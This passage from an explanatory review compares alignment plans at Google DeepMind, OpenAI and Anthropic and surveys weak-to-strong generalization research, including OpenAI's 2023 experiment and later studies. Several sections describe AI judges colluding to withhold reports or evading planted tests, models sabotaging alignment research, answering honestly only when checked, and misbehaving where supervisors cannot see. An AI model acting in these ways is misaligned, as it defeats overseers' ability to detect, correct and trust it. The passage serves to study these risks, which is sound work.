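Even for misalignment, they thought oversight dealt with only one of two causes. Amplified oversight is meant for specification gaming, in which the model exploits a flawed reward, as the robot hand did when it only seemed to grasp an object. The other cause is goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that fits everything its developers rewarded in training but leads to different behaviour in new situations. Perfect ratings in training wouldn't rule this out, because many different goals can earn the same ratings. Shah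 and colleagues had already said in 2024 that amplified oversight was "not clearly sufficient to ensure alignment" even if it worked perfectly. They proposed looking for situations in which the model fails and including them in its training.

Cost also limits oversight. Even if people and their AI assistants could judge any action correctly, they couldn't afford to judge them all. Shah and colleagues proposed that a cheaper AI judge check most of a system's outputs and pass the most suspicious to a better one. The cheaper judge might also be misaligned and deliberately fail to report bad behaviour. Shah and colleagues answered that a colluding judge would have to do this almost every time. If it flagged a certain kind of bad action half the time, a system that tried it ten times would have about a one in a thousand chance of escaping notice, assuming each verdict was independent. Developers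 could also test the judge with planted examples of bad behaviour, but they might miss a judge that withheld reports only when it saw a signal the examples lacked.

The researchers also made plans in case all of this failed. They proposed treating the model as a company would treat an employee it didn't trust, by limiting its access, logging its actions and monitoring for unusual behavior. These measures are meant to prevent severe harm even if the model has the wrong goals.

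### Google DeepMind's decision to defer superintelligence

Shah and colleagues' plan differed most from OpenAI's in the kind of system it was for. They considered AI that matches or exceeds the top 1 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and left the new risks of superintelligence to future research. They thought oversight could work for a system moderately more capable than its overseers, "even if it would not work with superintelligence".

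Google DeepMind was as unsure as OpenAI about how fast AI would develop, and considered it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030. OpenAI had responded to this uncertainty by choosing the harder target, but Google DeepMind concentrated on methods that developers could quickly add to their existing systems. Postponing work on superintelligence made sense only if AI advanced without large, sudden jumps relative to the increase in computing and research effort. Shah and colleagues stated this assumption and defended it over several pages.

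They did sketch a route to superintelligence, which resembles Leike's chain of systems, each helping to align the next. They argued that this would work only if the model had the right goals, since a model that was only contained would have no reason to do its best and might sabotage the research. Monitoring and security could protect people from a contained model but would not help them align its successor. Oversight is therefore more important than its place in a long list suggests, because it is the first step in training the aligned model that the route depends on.

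Shah and colleagues considered their plan most similar to Anthropic's, though theirs put much more emphasis on training for unusual situations, monitoring and security. They described OpenAI as focused on automating alignment research, which they supported as a way to speed up the work but not as the primary aim. They had more hope for debate than for relying on a model to generalize beyond flawed supervision, because they did not think researchers understood generalization well enough to control it.

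Google DeepMind's statements in 2026 have the same emphasis. Rohin Shah, who leads the company's AGI safety and alignment work, told Wiblin that there was "no particularly compelling argument" that catastrophic misalignment would happen by default, but that he found it plausible enough to justify a lot of work. *Rohin Shah on AGI safety* quotes him as saying that his team usually looked between three months and five years ahead, and that its goal wasn't to learn how to align superintelligence "or else do nothing". Shah told 80,000 Hours that these were his own opinions.

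In September 2026, Google and DeepMind launched an institute for research and essays on AGI (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). In one of the first essays on the DeepMind Institute's website, Shah and Anca Dragan argue that developers must preserve people's ability to read a model's written reasoning, so that people can monitor it for scheming and deception. Amplified oversight also tries to uncover a system's reasons. Reading the written reasoning can reveal them, provided that it is the model's real reasoning.

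In an essay that year, Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, wrote more generally that people will need robust safeguards to keep control of AI systems that improve themselves (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, 2026). He proposed a standards body within the US government to test the most capable models. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that testing would show whether a model was dangerous, but that there was no plan for what to do if it was.

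### How far the three labs agreed

| Lab | The problem | Place of human supervision | What else was hard | Deadline or resources | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Making AI safe and steerable as it approaches and passes human intelligence | "Likely to be a central issue"; one of six research directions | Telling aligned models from deceptive ones; competitive races | No deadline or compute pledge | March 2023 |
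| OpenAI | Making AI much smarter than people follow human intent | The main reason current methods will fail | Generalization; hidden problems inside models; governance | Four years; 20 per cent of compute secured to date | July 2023 |
| Google DeepMind: Shah and colleagues | Preventing existential risks from AI | One of three big bets | Behaviour in new situations; detecting dangerous capabilities | No deadline; about 30 to 50 people | August 2024 |
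| Google DeepMind: Shah and colleagues | Preventing severe harm from misuse and misalignment | First step against misalignment | Misuse; behaviour in new situations; cost of oversight; governance | No deadline or compute pledge | April 2025 |

All three labs believed that people would struggle to judge AI systems more capable than themselves and wanted AI to help them do it, but only OpenAI based its public case on that difficulty.

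Some of the contrast comes from the kind of document each lab wrote. OpenAI was recruiting for one new team among several, and its announcement ended with a request for applications. Anthropic was explaining its whole company's strategy, and Google DeepMind was setting out a research programme in more than a hundred pages. OpenAI called superintelligence alignment only "one of the most important unsolved technical problems of our time". Besides supervision, its plan included checks and stress tests like those the other two labs proposed.

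But the type of document doesn't explain why OpenAI ruled out current methods when Anthropic thought they might be enough, why it aimed at superintelligence when Google DeepMind put that off, or why it set a four-year deadline when neither of the others did.

Whether the labs "declared this the crux" also depends on what "this" means. OpenAI asked how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. Nearly everything Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote about alignment could count as part of an answer, so agreeing on that question only means agreeing that alignment matters. Of the three labs, only OpenAI made the narrower claim that human supervision is the obstacle on which the rest depends. Anthropic thought that a lab that overcame this obstacle might still be unable to tell an aligned model from a deceptive one, and Google DeepMind thought that a perfectly supervised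 model might still go wrong in a new situation.

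## The weak-to-strong experiment of December 2023

OpenAI's Superalignment team published its first paper on 14 December 2023, five months after the company announced the team. The paper tested whether a model can generalize beyond its supervisor's flawed judgement. Nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on, so earlier research had been mostly theoretical, or had studied people supervising models less capable than themselves.

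### A small model in place of the human

Burns and colleagues used an analogy in which a small language model stands in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superhuman system. The small model labels a set of examples, making many mistakes, and the large model trains on the labels. If the large model only learns to repeat those mistakes, people should worry that a superhuman model would also learn the mistakes they make when rating work they can't follow. If it does much better than its labels, it has probably drawn on knowledge it already had, and people might be able to draw on a superhuman model's knowledge in the same way.

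All the language models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. "GPT-2-level" in the paper means a small member of this family, not GPT-2 itself. The models were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The researchers then fine-tuned them, or trained them further on one particular task.

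Each experiment needed three training runs. Suppose the task is to say whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct.

1. The researchers fine-tune the small model on half of the questions, using the correct answers. This model is the weak supervisor. It then labels the other half, giving a probability that each proposed answer is correct.
2. They fine-tune the large model on the second half, using the weak supervisor's labels. This model is the strong student, and it never sees the correct answers.
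3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on the correct answers, or ground-truth labels. Its score is the ceiling, which stands for what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

The researchers then give all three models the same test and mark it against the correct answers, which people already know. With a real superhuman model, people wouldn't know the answers, so the third run would be impossible and nobody could tell how far the student had fallen short.

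### Performance gap recovered

The researchers summarized each experiment in one number, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

If the weak supervisor gets 60 per cent of the test right and the ceiling is 90 per cent, the gap is 30 points. A student that scores 75 per cent has recovered 15 of them, so its PGR is 0.5. A perfect copy of the supervisor would score 60 per cent and have a PGR of zero, and a student that did worse than its supervisor would have a negative PGR.

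PGR makes it easy to compare very different tasks, and Anthropic was still using it in 2026. But it can make a trivial improvement look large. If the supervisor scores 89 per cent and the student 89.8 per cent, with a ceiling of 90 per cent, the PGR is again 0.8, though the student has gained less than one point instead of 24. On a test of 1,000 questions, luck alone typically moves a score by about a point, so the same student could easily have had a PGR of zero or of more than 1. When EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the experiment, it left out four datasets on which the supervisor's score, the student's score and the ceiling were all above 0.999 out of 1.

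PGR also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose the models are checking 100 programs, 16 of which contain a security hole. One student makes 16 mistakes spread across all kinds of programs. Another judges every sound program correctly but passes all 16 that have a hole. Both score 84 per cent and, with the same supervisor and ceiling as before, have a PGR of 0.8. The second student is useless as a safety check, and developers who used it as a reward model would reward programs with holes as highly as sound ones.

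Even a PGR of 1 means only that the student has matched the ceiling, so in the first example it would still get one answer in ten wrong.

### Results of plain fine-tuning

The researchers first tried plain fine-tuning, with nothing to discourage the student from copying its supervisor. The student still outperformed the supervisor in almost every setting, but the margin depended heavily on the task.

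The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as science, ethics, common sense and the sentiment of tweets. The researchers turned them into yes-or-no questions and balanced the answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Students recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak. Larger students recovered a larger share, and the largest often recovered more than half. This trend was encouraging, because the gap between people and AI systems will presumably widen.

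In their introduction, Burns and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when they fine-tuned it on a GPT-2-level model's labels, and nearly 80 per cent with their best method. The results section gives a median across the language tasks, for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, of about 25 per cent with plain fine-tuning and nearly 80 with the best method. So the method helped more than the introduction suggests, and plain fine-tuning did worse when the supervisor and student differed most in size.

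In a talk that OpenAI posted in February 2024, Burns and colleagues gave an example in which the GPT-2-level model scored about 62 per cent and GPT-4's ceiling was about 90 per cent. A student that recovered a quarter of that gap would score 69 per cent, one that recovered half would score 76, and one that recovered 80 per cent would score about 84.

Chess was harder. The researchers used puzzles with one best move, which the model had to write out instead of answering yes or no. Students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40 per cent when the supervisor was close to them in size. For any given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share than smaller ones, the reverse of the language results. Some students did worse than the same base model with no training on puzzles. The base models' training data already included records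 of many games between good players, so a very weak supervisor's labels had apparently made them worse at something they could do before.

The third task was the closest to RLHF. The researchers used the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models. They gave each model a conversation and two replies, and trained it to predict which reply a human rater had preferred. The students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap, and almost never more than 20 per cent, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student.

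"Ground truth" means less in this task than in the others, because it is whatever the raters chose. A student that reached the ceiling would predict the raters' choices as well as a model trained directly on them, and it would reproduce any mistakes the raters shared.

The researchers also omitted the last step of RLHF, training a chatbot against the reward models. They measured the reward models' accuracy but couldn't see whether a chatbot would learn to exploit their mistakes. Leike, a co-author of the paper, wrote in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that the team had not yet studied how well a model trained on weak labels would hold up when another model was trained against it.

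### The confidence loss

A student can beat its supervisor only by disagreeing with it, and plain fine-tuning penalizes every disagreement. With unlimited data and training time, the student should end up copying its supervisor perfectly. The students in the experiment agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have picked up some of the supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the two models was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the student had gone through the data once.

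The most successful remedy was an extra term in the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. The ordinary loss is the cross-entropy, written CE, which grows as the student's predicted probability moves away from the supervisor's label. The auxiliary confidence loss adds a second cross-entropy, between the student's prediction and the student's own answer rounded to a firm yes or no:

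loss = (1 − α) × CE(student's prediction, supervisor's label) + α × CE(student's prediction, student's rounded answer)

The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The formula is equivalent to training the student towards a blend of the two answers:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's rounded answer

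Suppose the supervisor gives a program a 30 per cent chance of being safe, and the student gives it 80 per cent. Plain fine-tuning moves the student's estimate towards 30 per cent, which would reverse its answer. With α at 0.75, the student's 80 per cent rounds up to 1, and the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5 per cent. The student keeps its answer, with slightly more confidence.

At that weight, the target is at least 75 per cent whenever the student's answer rounds to yes, whatever the supervisor's label is, so no single label can reverse an answer by itself. The supervisor presumably has most of its influence early on, when α is small and the student is still learning the task. After that, the target depends mostly on the student's own answers.

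The researchers chose the rounding threshold so that exactly half of the answers in each batch rounded to yes. They knew this was the right proportion because they had balanced the datasets themselves. For an unbalanced task, they noted, developers should estimate the proportion from the weak supervisor's predictions. The balancing made little difference in most cases but helped significantly in a few. Nobody would know in advance what share of a superhuman model's programs were safe, and an estimate from a weak supervisor could be wrong in the same way as its labels.

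The confidence loss produced the rise from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. On some datasets, a supervisor with around 60 per cent accuracy brought GPT-4 to almost 90 per cent, close to its ceiling. The loss seems to have worked for the intended reason, since students agreed with their supervisors less often, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. But it made results worse on two or three of the 22 datasets, did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, and didn't help with reward modelling.

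The method assumes that a capable student is usually right when it confidently disagrees with its supervisor. This is reasonable for science questions, where GPT-4 knows far more than a GPT-2-level model. A listener at the talk worried about what would happen to alignment if training encouraged the stronger model to trust its own intuition. Burns and colleagues answered that the supervisors would probably be people trying to communicate what they wanted to a more capable model, and that they did not really think of the method as passing alignment from one model to another.

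This doesn't fully answer the worry. The confidence loss would strengthen the model's view both when it disagrees with people about whether a program hides its errors and when it disagrees with them about whether hiding errors is acceptable. In the first case, the model may simply have read the code more carefully, but better reading doesn't settle the second.

### Bootstrapping and generative fine-tuning

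The researchers also tried bootstrapping, a small version of the July plan's chain of systems. The smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels new data for the next, and so on up to the largest. They used two models between the first supervisor and the final student.

Bootstrapping worked well in chess, because students there learned much more from a supervisor close to their own size. In an invented example, a small model solves 30 per cent of puzzles, and three successively larger models could solve 45, 60 and 75 per cent with perfect labels. If each model learns from the one before it and recovers 40 per cent of the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and what it could reach with perfect labels, the three reach 36, 46 and 57 per cent. If the largest model instead learns directly from the smallest and recovers only 10 per cent of the gap, it reaches 34.5 per cent.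 The real results had the same pattern. As the students got larger, accuracy levelled off with plain fine-tuning but kept rising with bootstrapping.

Bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Small steps help only if small gaps are easier to cross than large ones, and in those tasks they weren't. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain bootstrapping would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors. The chess result is also a limited test of Leike's chain, because each model only had to label moves, whereas his systems would have to invent better alignment methods for their successors.

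The researchers used a different method for reward modelling because they suspected that comparing two replies was an unnatural task for a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Before showing the student any labels, they trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including the replies that raters had ranked worst, without indicating which replies the raters preferred. This method, called unsupervised generative fine-tuning, is meant to make the task more prominent in the model's internal representations, so that training on weak labels can bring it out.

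The extra step raised the share of the gap recovered by about 10 to 20 percentage points. The ceiling model got the same preparation, so the comparison was fair. But the researchers warned that people or stronger models had written some of the replies, so the student may have learned from better examples than would be available to a superhuman model.

The researchers also calculated the effect of stopping training when the student was most accurate. Combined with generative fine-tuning, this would have recovered about 30 to 40 per cent of the gap. They described it as cheating, because finding the right moment requires knowing the correct answers.

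| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | Method that helped | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language (22 datasets) | More than 20 per cent with very weak supervisors; often above 50 per cent for the largest students | Confidence loss | From about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent across the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors; above 40 per cent in some cases when the models were close in size | Bootstrapping | Accuracy kept rising with the student's size |
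| Reward modelling | About 10 per cent; almost never above 20 per cent | Generative fine-tuning | About 10 to 20 percentage points more |

None of the three methods worked in every setting. Several standard techniques for learning from unreliable labels did little or nothing. For example, keeping only the supervisor's highest-confidence labels helped when the labels were around 60 per cent accurate, but not when they were 70 to 80 per cent accurate.

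### Training only on easy examples

Supervisors could also label only what they can judge, such as the short programs in the payments example. Burns and colleagues tested this idea separately by training models on easy examples with correct labels.

In chess, the models trained on puzzles that people find easy. They improved on the test as a whole, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than models with no puzzle training, and sometimes slightly worse. The labels were all correct, so supervisor mistakes can't explain the failure. The language results were more hopeful. Large models trained only on easy questions often did well on the full test, although including harder questions generally improved the results.

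For the payments program, accurate ratings of short programs might therefore not be enough. Whether the model applied the same standard to a million lines would depend on whether judging long programs was more like the language tasks or more like chess, and people who couldn't judge long programs would have trouble finding out.

### Imitation saliency

The researchers named two main differences between their experiment and the problem it modeled, and thought both could make their results look too good. They called one "imitation saliency". A superhuman model will probably have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it should be very good at predicting what a person would say. If people then train it with their own ratings, it may easily learn to give the answer a person would give, even when it could give a better one.

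GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting the answers of small language models, so the experiment may have made it unusually easy for students to avoid copying their supervisors' mistakes. To the researchers' surprise, larger students copied these mistakes less than smaller students did, even though larger models are usually better at whatever they are trained to do.

Burns and colleagues tested this by making copying as easy as possible. They added a sentence to every question saying whether the weak supervisor thought the answer was correct, followed by "What do you think?" The student could then match its training labels just by repeating the supervisor's opinion. On average, almost all of the improvement disappeared. PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original questions to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to about 0.05 with the confidence loss, though that method still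 did noticeably better on several tasks.

Raters will not normally write their verdict into the question, so this is an extreme case, but a model that can reliably predict the verdict is in a similar position. The test suggests that the paper's most impressive result depended on the student being bad at predicting its supervisor, and people should not count on a superhuman model having the same weakness.

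A student's results depend on what kind of mistakes its labels contain and how easily it can predict them. The researchers created artificial sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places, and the students' results varied widely. When the mistakes fell at random, students could do much better than their labels. In a simplified test where the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, it did hardly any better than the supervisor. The hypothetical calculation about error-hiding programs supports the same conclusion. A PGR measured with a small model as the supervisor is therefore weak evidence of what would happen with people who were right equally often but made different mistakes.

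### Pretraining leakage

The other difference is "pretraining leakage". GPT-4 was pretrained on a large part of what people have written, which very probably included questions like those in the datasets, with good answers. The weak labels only had to bring out knowledge that people had already put into words. A superhuman model might have learned things that no person has written down, and these could be harder to bring out.

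The researchers had some evidence that the knowledge was easy to draw out. On many of the language tasks they checked, the largest models did about as well with five correctly answered examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning on correct labels. Five examples can't teach a model science or ethics, so most of the knowledge it needed must already have been in the model.

The researchers ran a test with images to see whether the effect survived without leakage. AlexNet, an older image-recognition model, supervised two newer models that had learned from pictures without labels saying what they contained. AlexNet labelled 56.6 per cent of the test images correctly. The first student reached 60.7 per cent against a ceiling of 63.7, and the second reached 64.2 per cent against a ceiling of 74.9. Their PGRs were 58 and 42 per cent respectively, although the second student gained almost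 twice as many points over AlexNet.

In the image test, students outperformed a weak supervisor without having seen the answers beforehand. But people are good at recognizing what is in a picture, so the test doesn't show that the same would happen with superhuman knowledge.

### Grounds for hope and for doubt about RLHF

Burns and colleagues found the results "highly encouraging", but also took them as evidence that plain RLHF would scale poorly to superhuman models. The results are encouraging because a student that scores 69 per cent has beaten its 62 per cent supervisor. But that student is still 21 points short of what it could do with correct labels, which is a reason not to rely on plain fine-tuning.

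One reason for hope was that strong students nearly always did better than their supervisors, though nobody fully understood why. Another was that a small change to the loss greatly improved results on language tasks. The experiments also made the problem much easier to study, because they needed no human raters and other researchers could run them with any pair of models. Burns and colleagues released their code, and OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for work on aligning superhuman systems.

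In the December version, Burns and colleagues warned that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models. The warning rests mainly on the results for reward modelling, which RLHF depends on. Weak supervision worked worst on that task, and neither the confidence loss nor bootstrapping helped. In the version for the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024, they changed "will likely" to "may". The softer wording seems right, since the experiment used small models in place of people and left out the reinforcement learning.

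If imitation saliency and pretraining leakage make the real problem harder than the experiment, some of the hopeful results will disappear, but the failures will remain. The size of the gap might make the real problem easier. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike made what he called a rough educated guess that the team needed methods for models up to about 10,000 times beyond human level, measured by the effective computing power used to train them. The experiment had covered gaps of up to about ten million times. A smaller gap would be a real advantage in chess, but in reward modelling the students did poorly even across small gaps.

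Both conclusions are about whether a model can apply what it knows when its training labels are poor, and both rest on the assumption that it isn't trying to mislead anyone. Burns and colleagues included this in the assumptions behind their plan. They assumed that a base model would be highly intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so would not start out deceptive. They did not claim that this was true by default, and said that researchers needed to check it. A student that answered honestly only when it expected someone to check could have an excellent PGR, because researchers can calculate a PGR only on questions they can mark.

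Leike similarly argued that using the method on questions people can't check would mean taking a "leap of faith on generalization", and that a superhuman model would probably detect when people were taking it. He thought this would be a natural moment for the model to act against them, and said he was not a fan of the leap. He still thought the method could be a useful check on other methods. Developers could train their main model in some other way, train a copy of it on weak human labels, and look for places where their answers differed.

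## Tests of the weak-to-strong result since 2024

OpenAI's language experiments of December 2023 used only its own models, so the result might have depended on something specific to them. In 2024, EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with two open models. The supervisor was Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and the student was Llama 3 8B, which has 16 times as many. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. If wins and losses had been equally likely, it would have won all 21 about once in two million tries.

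Burns and colleagues needed the correct answers to find the best moment to stop training. EleutherAI stopped training each student when it best predicted a fresh set of the supervisor's labels, which developers could do without knowing the correct answers.

Attempts to enlarge the effect mostly failed. The confidence loss, which trains the student partly towards its own answers, beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of the 21 datasets. If the two methods were equally good, it would win on at least that many only about 1.3 per cent of the time. But tests that account for the size of each difference gave only weak evidence of a benefit, with p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. The loss seems to have helped a little on most datasets and hurt by a larger amount on a few. Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit for models of this size, so the result doesn't contradict what they reported for GPT-4.

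EleutherAI also had the trained student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this did not consistently improve results. In other experiments, the researchers dropped or replaced suspicious labels using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. These methods generally did worse than plain fine-tuning. The researchers suggested that plain fine-tuning may already bring out nearly all of the strong model's knowledge about such tasks.

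The size of the effect still varies a great deal. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used GPT-2 to supervise Qwen-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. With plain fine-tuning, the student scored 13 percentage points higher than its supervisor on science questions, but only one point higher on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. With the confidence loss, it scored nearly three points lower than its supervisor on BoolQ.

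### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

A student trained to match flawed labels ought to end up with the same flaws. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions it can't, because some of the flaws are patterns that the student is unable to reproduce. They call the remaining disagreement between the trained student and its labels the misfit, and showed that

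student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where all three are averages of squared differences.

Suppose the task is to estimate how long programs take to run. Two programs each take 10 seconds, and the supervisor's estimates are 8 and 14. The student represents programs by what they do, and these two do the same thing, so it has to give both the same estimate, and the one that best fits 8 and 14 is 11.

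- The supervisor's error is (2² + 4²) ÷ 2 = 10.
- The misfit is (3² + 3²) ÷ 2 = 9.
- The student's error is (1² + 1²) ÷ 2 = 1, which is exactly 10 − 9.

If the supervisor had answered 14 both times, the student would also have answered 14. The misfit would be zero, and the student would be as wrong as its supervisor. So the student removes mistakes that don't fit its representation of the problem and copies those that do. The payments example showed the same difference between random and consistent rater mistakes.

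The theorem needs two main assumptions. The first is that the set of answers available to the student is convex, meaning that any blend of two available answers is also available. The proof then treats training as finding the point in that set nearest to the supervisor's answers, and applies a version of Pythagoras's theorem. This assumption holds if developers train only the last layer of a network, but not generally if they train all of it. The second assumption is that the truth is among the student's available answers. This would fail if the two programs really took 8 and 14 seconds. The supervisor would then have been right, but the misfit would still be 9, so the student's error would be 9 higher than the supervisor's. Charikar and colleagues relaxed the second assumption by adding some error terms.

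They also swapped the models, so that the better one did the supervising. The graphs were mirror images of the earlier ones, and the student lost about as much accuracy as it disagreed with its supervisor. Developers can measure misfit without knowing any correct answers, since it only compares the student with its labels. But they can't tell from misfit alone which of the two is right.

On artificial data, the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit. Charikar and colleagues also tried real data on the physical properties of molecules, with several small networks supervising a larger one. They published figures for eight supervisors on lipophilicity, which is how readily a substance dissolves in fat. In all eight cases, the student's error exceeded the supervisor's error minus the misfit by between 0.04 and 0.17, on errors of a little over 1. The simple inequality therefore slightly overstated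 the gain, as the version with extra error terms allows. It still identified the best of the eight students, but the calculation requires the supervisor's true error, which nobody would know on questions that people can't mark.

The original proof covered tasks where the answer is a number, but most of OpenAI's tasks were yes-or-no questions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extended the proof to classification with the cross-entropy loss that OpenAI used. The paper also partly relaxed the convexity assumption by combining several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

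### What the student brings from pretraining

In the misfit account, the student's advantage comes from how it represents the problem before it sees any labels. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how that advantage develops. They used copies of two open models that the developers had saved throughout pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. For each copy, a model from the same family with about a billion parameters supplied reward-modelling labels on whether replies were helpful or harmless.

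The earliest copies, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, failed to beat their supervisors. Students then improved as pretraining went on, until their accuracy levelled off and only fluctuated.

Yao and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which the right answer to a task is a direction in a space with very many dimensions. A student that starts from random numbers points almost at right angles to that direction, typically more than 89 degrees away in 10,000 dimensions. Each training example then provides too little information about the right direction to outweigh the noise. Pretraining starts the student closer, and within a certain region even a biased supervisor's labels move it closer still, up to a limit that depends on the supervisor's bias. In one simulation, a student that started about 84 degrees away never beat its supervisor. Students that started within about 46 degrees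 quickly beat theirs, then slowly got worse as training on the weak labels continued.

The experiment on real language models is less decisive than the number of copies suggests. Yao and colleagues froze each model and trained only a single layer on top, so a student could use only what that layer could extract from the pretrained model, which is very little if the model has barely been trained. They also found that weak-to-strong accuracy closely followed how well a simple linear classifier could read the relevant concept from the model, but some of that correlation is built in because the two measurements are so similar. The results fit the view that weak labels draw out existing knowledge, but they don't show what would happen if a poorly pretrained model could change all its parameters.

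A student that has not been pretrained can still outperform its supervisor if the data has the right structure. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) proved this for small image-recognition networks in *From Linear to Nonlinear*. Their images can contain easy clues, such as a dog's face, hard clues, such as its tail, and irrelevant detail, such as grass. The supervisor can use only the easy clues, and guesses when an image has none.

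Suppose that 40 images in 100 have only easy clues, 50 have both kinds, and 10 have only hard ones. The supervisor labels the first 90 correctly and guesses right on half of the rest, so it scores 95 per cent. The 50 images with both kinds of clue have correct labels and show the tail as well as the face, so a student can learn about tails from them and then correct its supervisor on the images that show only a tail. Oh and colleagues proved that, with plenty of data, the student can get almost everything right while still disagreeing with some of its training labels. In their experiments, training the student until it matched every label brought it back to roughly its supervisor's level. With little data, the student memorizes irrelevant detail, and whether this does harm depends on how much data there is.

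For the payments program, the equivalent would be enough code in which a flaw that raters miss appears alongside one they notice. The argument also depends on the supervisor guessing when it sees no easy clue, so it doesn't cover raters who are consistently wrong.

### When supervisor and student make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far supervisors and students share mistakes. Counting agreements is misleading, because two accurate models agree most of the time by being right. If each gets 90 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82 per cent (both right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent). Agreement on 91 per cent, halfway between 82 per cent and perfect agreement, would give a similarity of 0.5. Their measure also accounts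 for each model's confidence and, on multiple-choice questions, for whether two wrong models picked the same wrong answer.

Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets, for a total of 180 training runs. Students gained more on tasks where they resembled their supervisors less, as the misfit theory predicts, though a correlation across tasks can have other causes. They also argue that a supervisor may have knowledge its student lacks, and that a student able to combine both models' knowledge could exceed the ceiling used to calculate PGR.

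Their other main finding was that, among widely used models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. A lab that uses one strong model to supervise another may therefore get less correction than it expects. All nine AI judges in the study also favoured models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B, judging written answers without an answer key, passed 71 per cent of those from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model scored 51 per cent.

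Goel and colleagues compared models with other models. For superalignment, it matters more whether people's mistakes overlap as much with those of a system trained on their writing.

### Misbehaviour outside the supervisor's knowledge

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used a deliberately misleading incentive in *Super(ficial)-alignment* to test whether a student would behave well on matters its supervisor understood and badly on those it didn't. They imagined a student that learns from its supervisor's labels that the supervisor doesn't recognize amphetamine as a harmful drug, and then misbehaves on questions about methamphetamine, which the supervisor doesn't know about either.

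They started with reward modelling, using GPT-2 models as supervisors and larger GPT-2 and OPT models as students. Each supervisor learned from 4,000 correctly labelled comparisons between a harmless and a harmful reply, and labelled 4,000 more for the student. The researchers then trained the student in three ways:

1. on the supervisor's labels alone;
2. on the same labels, with an extra reward whenever the student leaned towards the harmful reply;
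3. on the same labels together with 4,000 examples of helpful replies, because helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes conflict.

A student trained in the second or third way gets some comparisons wrong that it would have got right if trained on the supervisor's labels alone. The deception score is the share of these new mistakes that are on comparisons the strong model knows and the weak one doesn't. A model "knows" a comparison if, after training on correct labels, it gives the right answer at least 75 per cent probability. If a conflicting goal causes 100 new mistakes and 30 of them are on such comparisons, the score is 30 per cent.

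Such mistakes appeared in almost all of the experiments, which later included Mistral and Llama 3 models and a second preference-training method. The score rose as the gap between the models widened. Training a medium-sized model first and using it to supervise the largest one reduced the score only somewhat.

"Deception" suggests an intention that this score can't detect. Even if a student's new mistakes were spread evenly across all questions, some would fall outside its supervisor's knowledge. A more capable student also knows more that its supervisor doesn't, so the score could rise with the capability gap for that reason alone. To show that a student was exploiting its supervisor's ignorance, researchers would need to find more mistakes in that area than chance would predict. But the practical danger doesn't depend on intent, because a supervisor won't notice if a conflicting reward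 makes a model worse in places the supervisor can't check. Such conflicts can arise in ordinary training, where it is normal to want a model to be both helpful and harmless.

### Reinforcement learning with unreliable rewards

OpenAI's experiment did not include reinforcement learning, which by 2026 had become a standard way to train models to reason. The model usually receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues studied what happens when that reward is unreliable. Pavel Izmailov co-wrote both this paper and OpenAI's 2023 paper.

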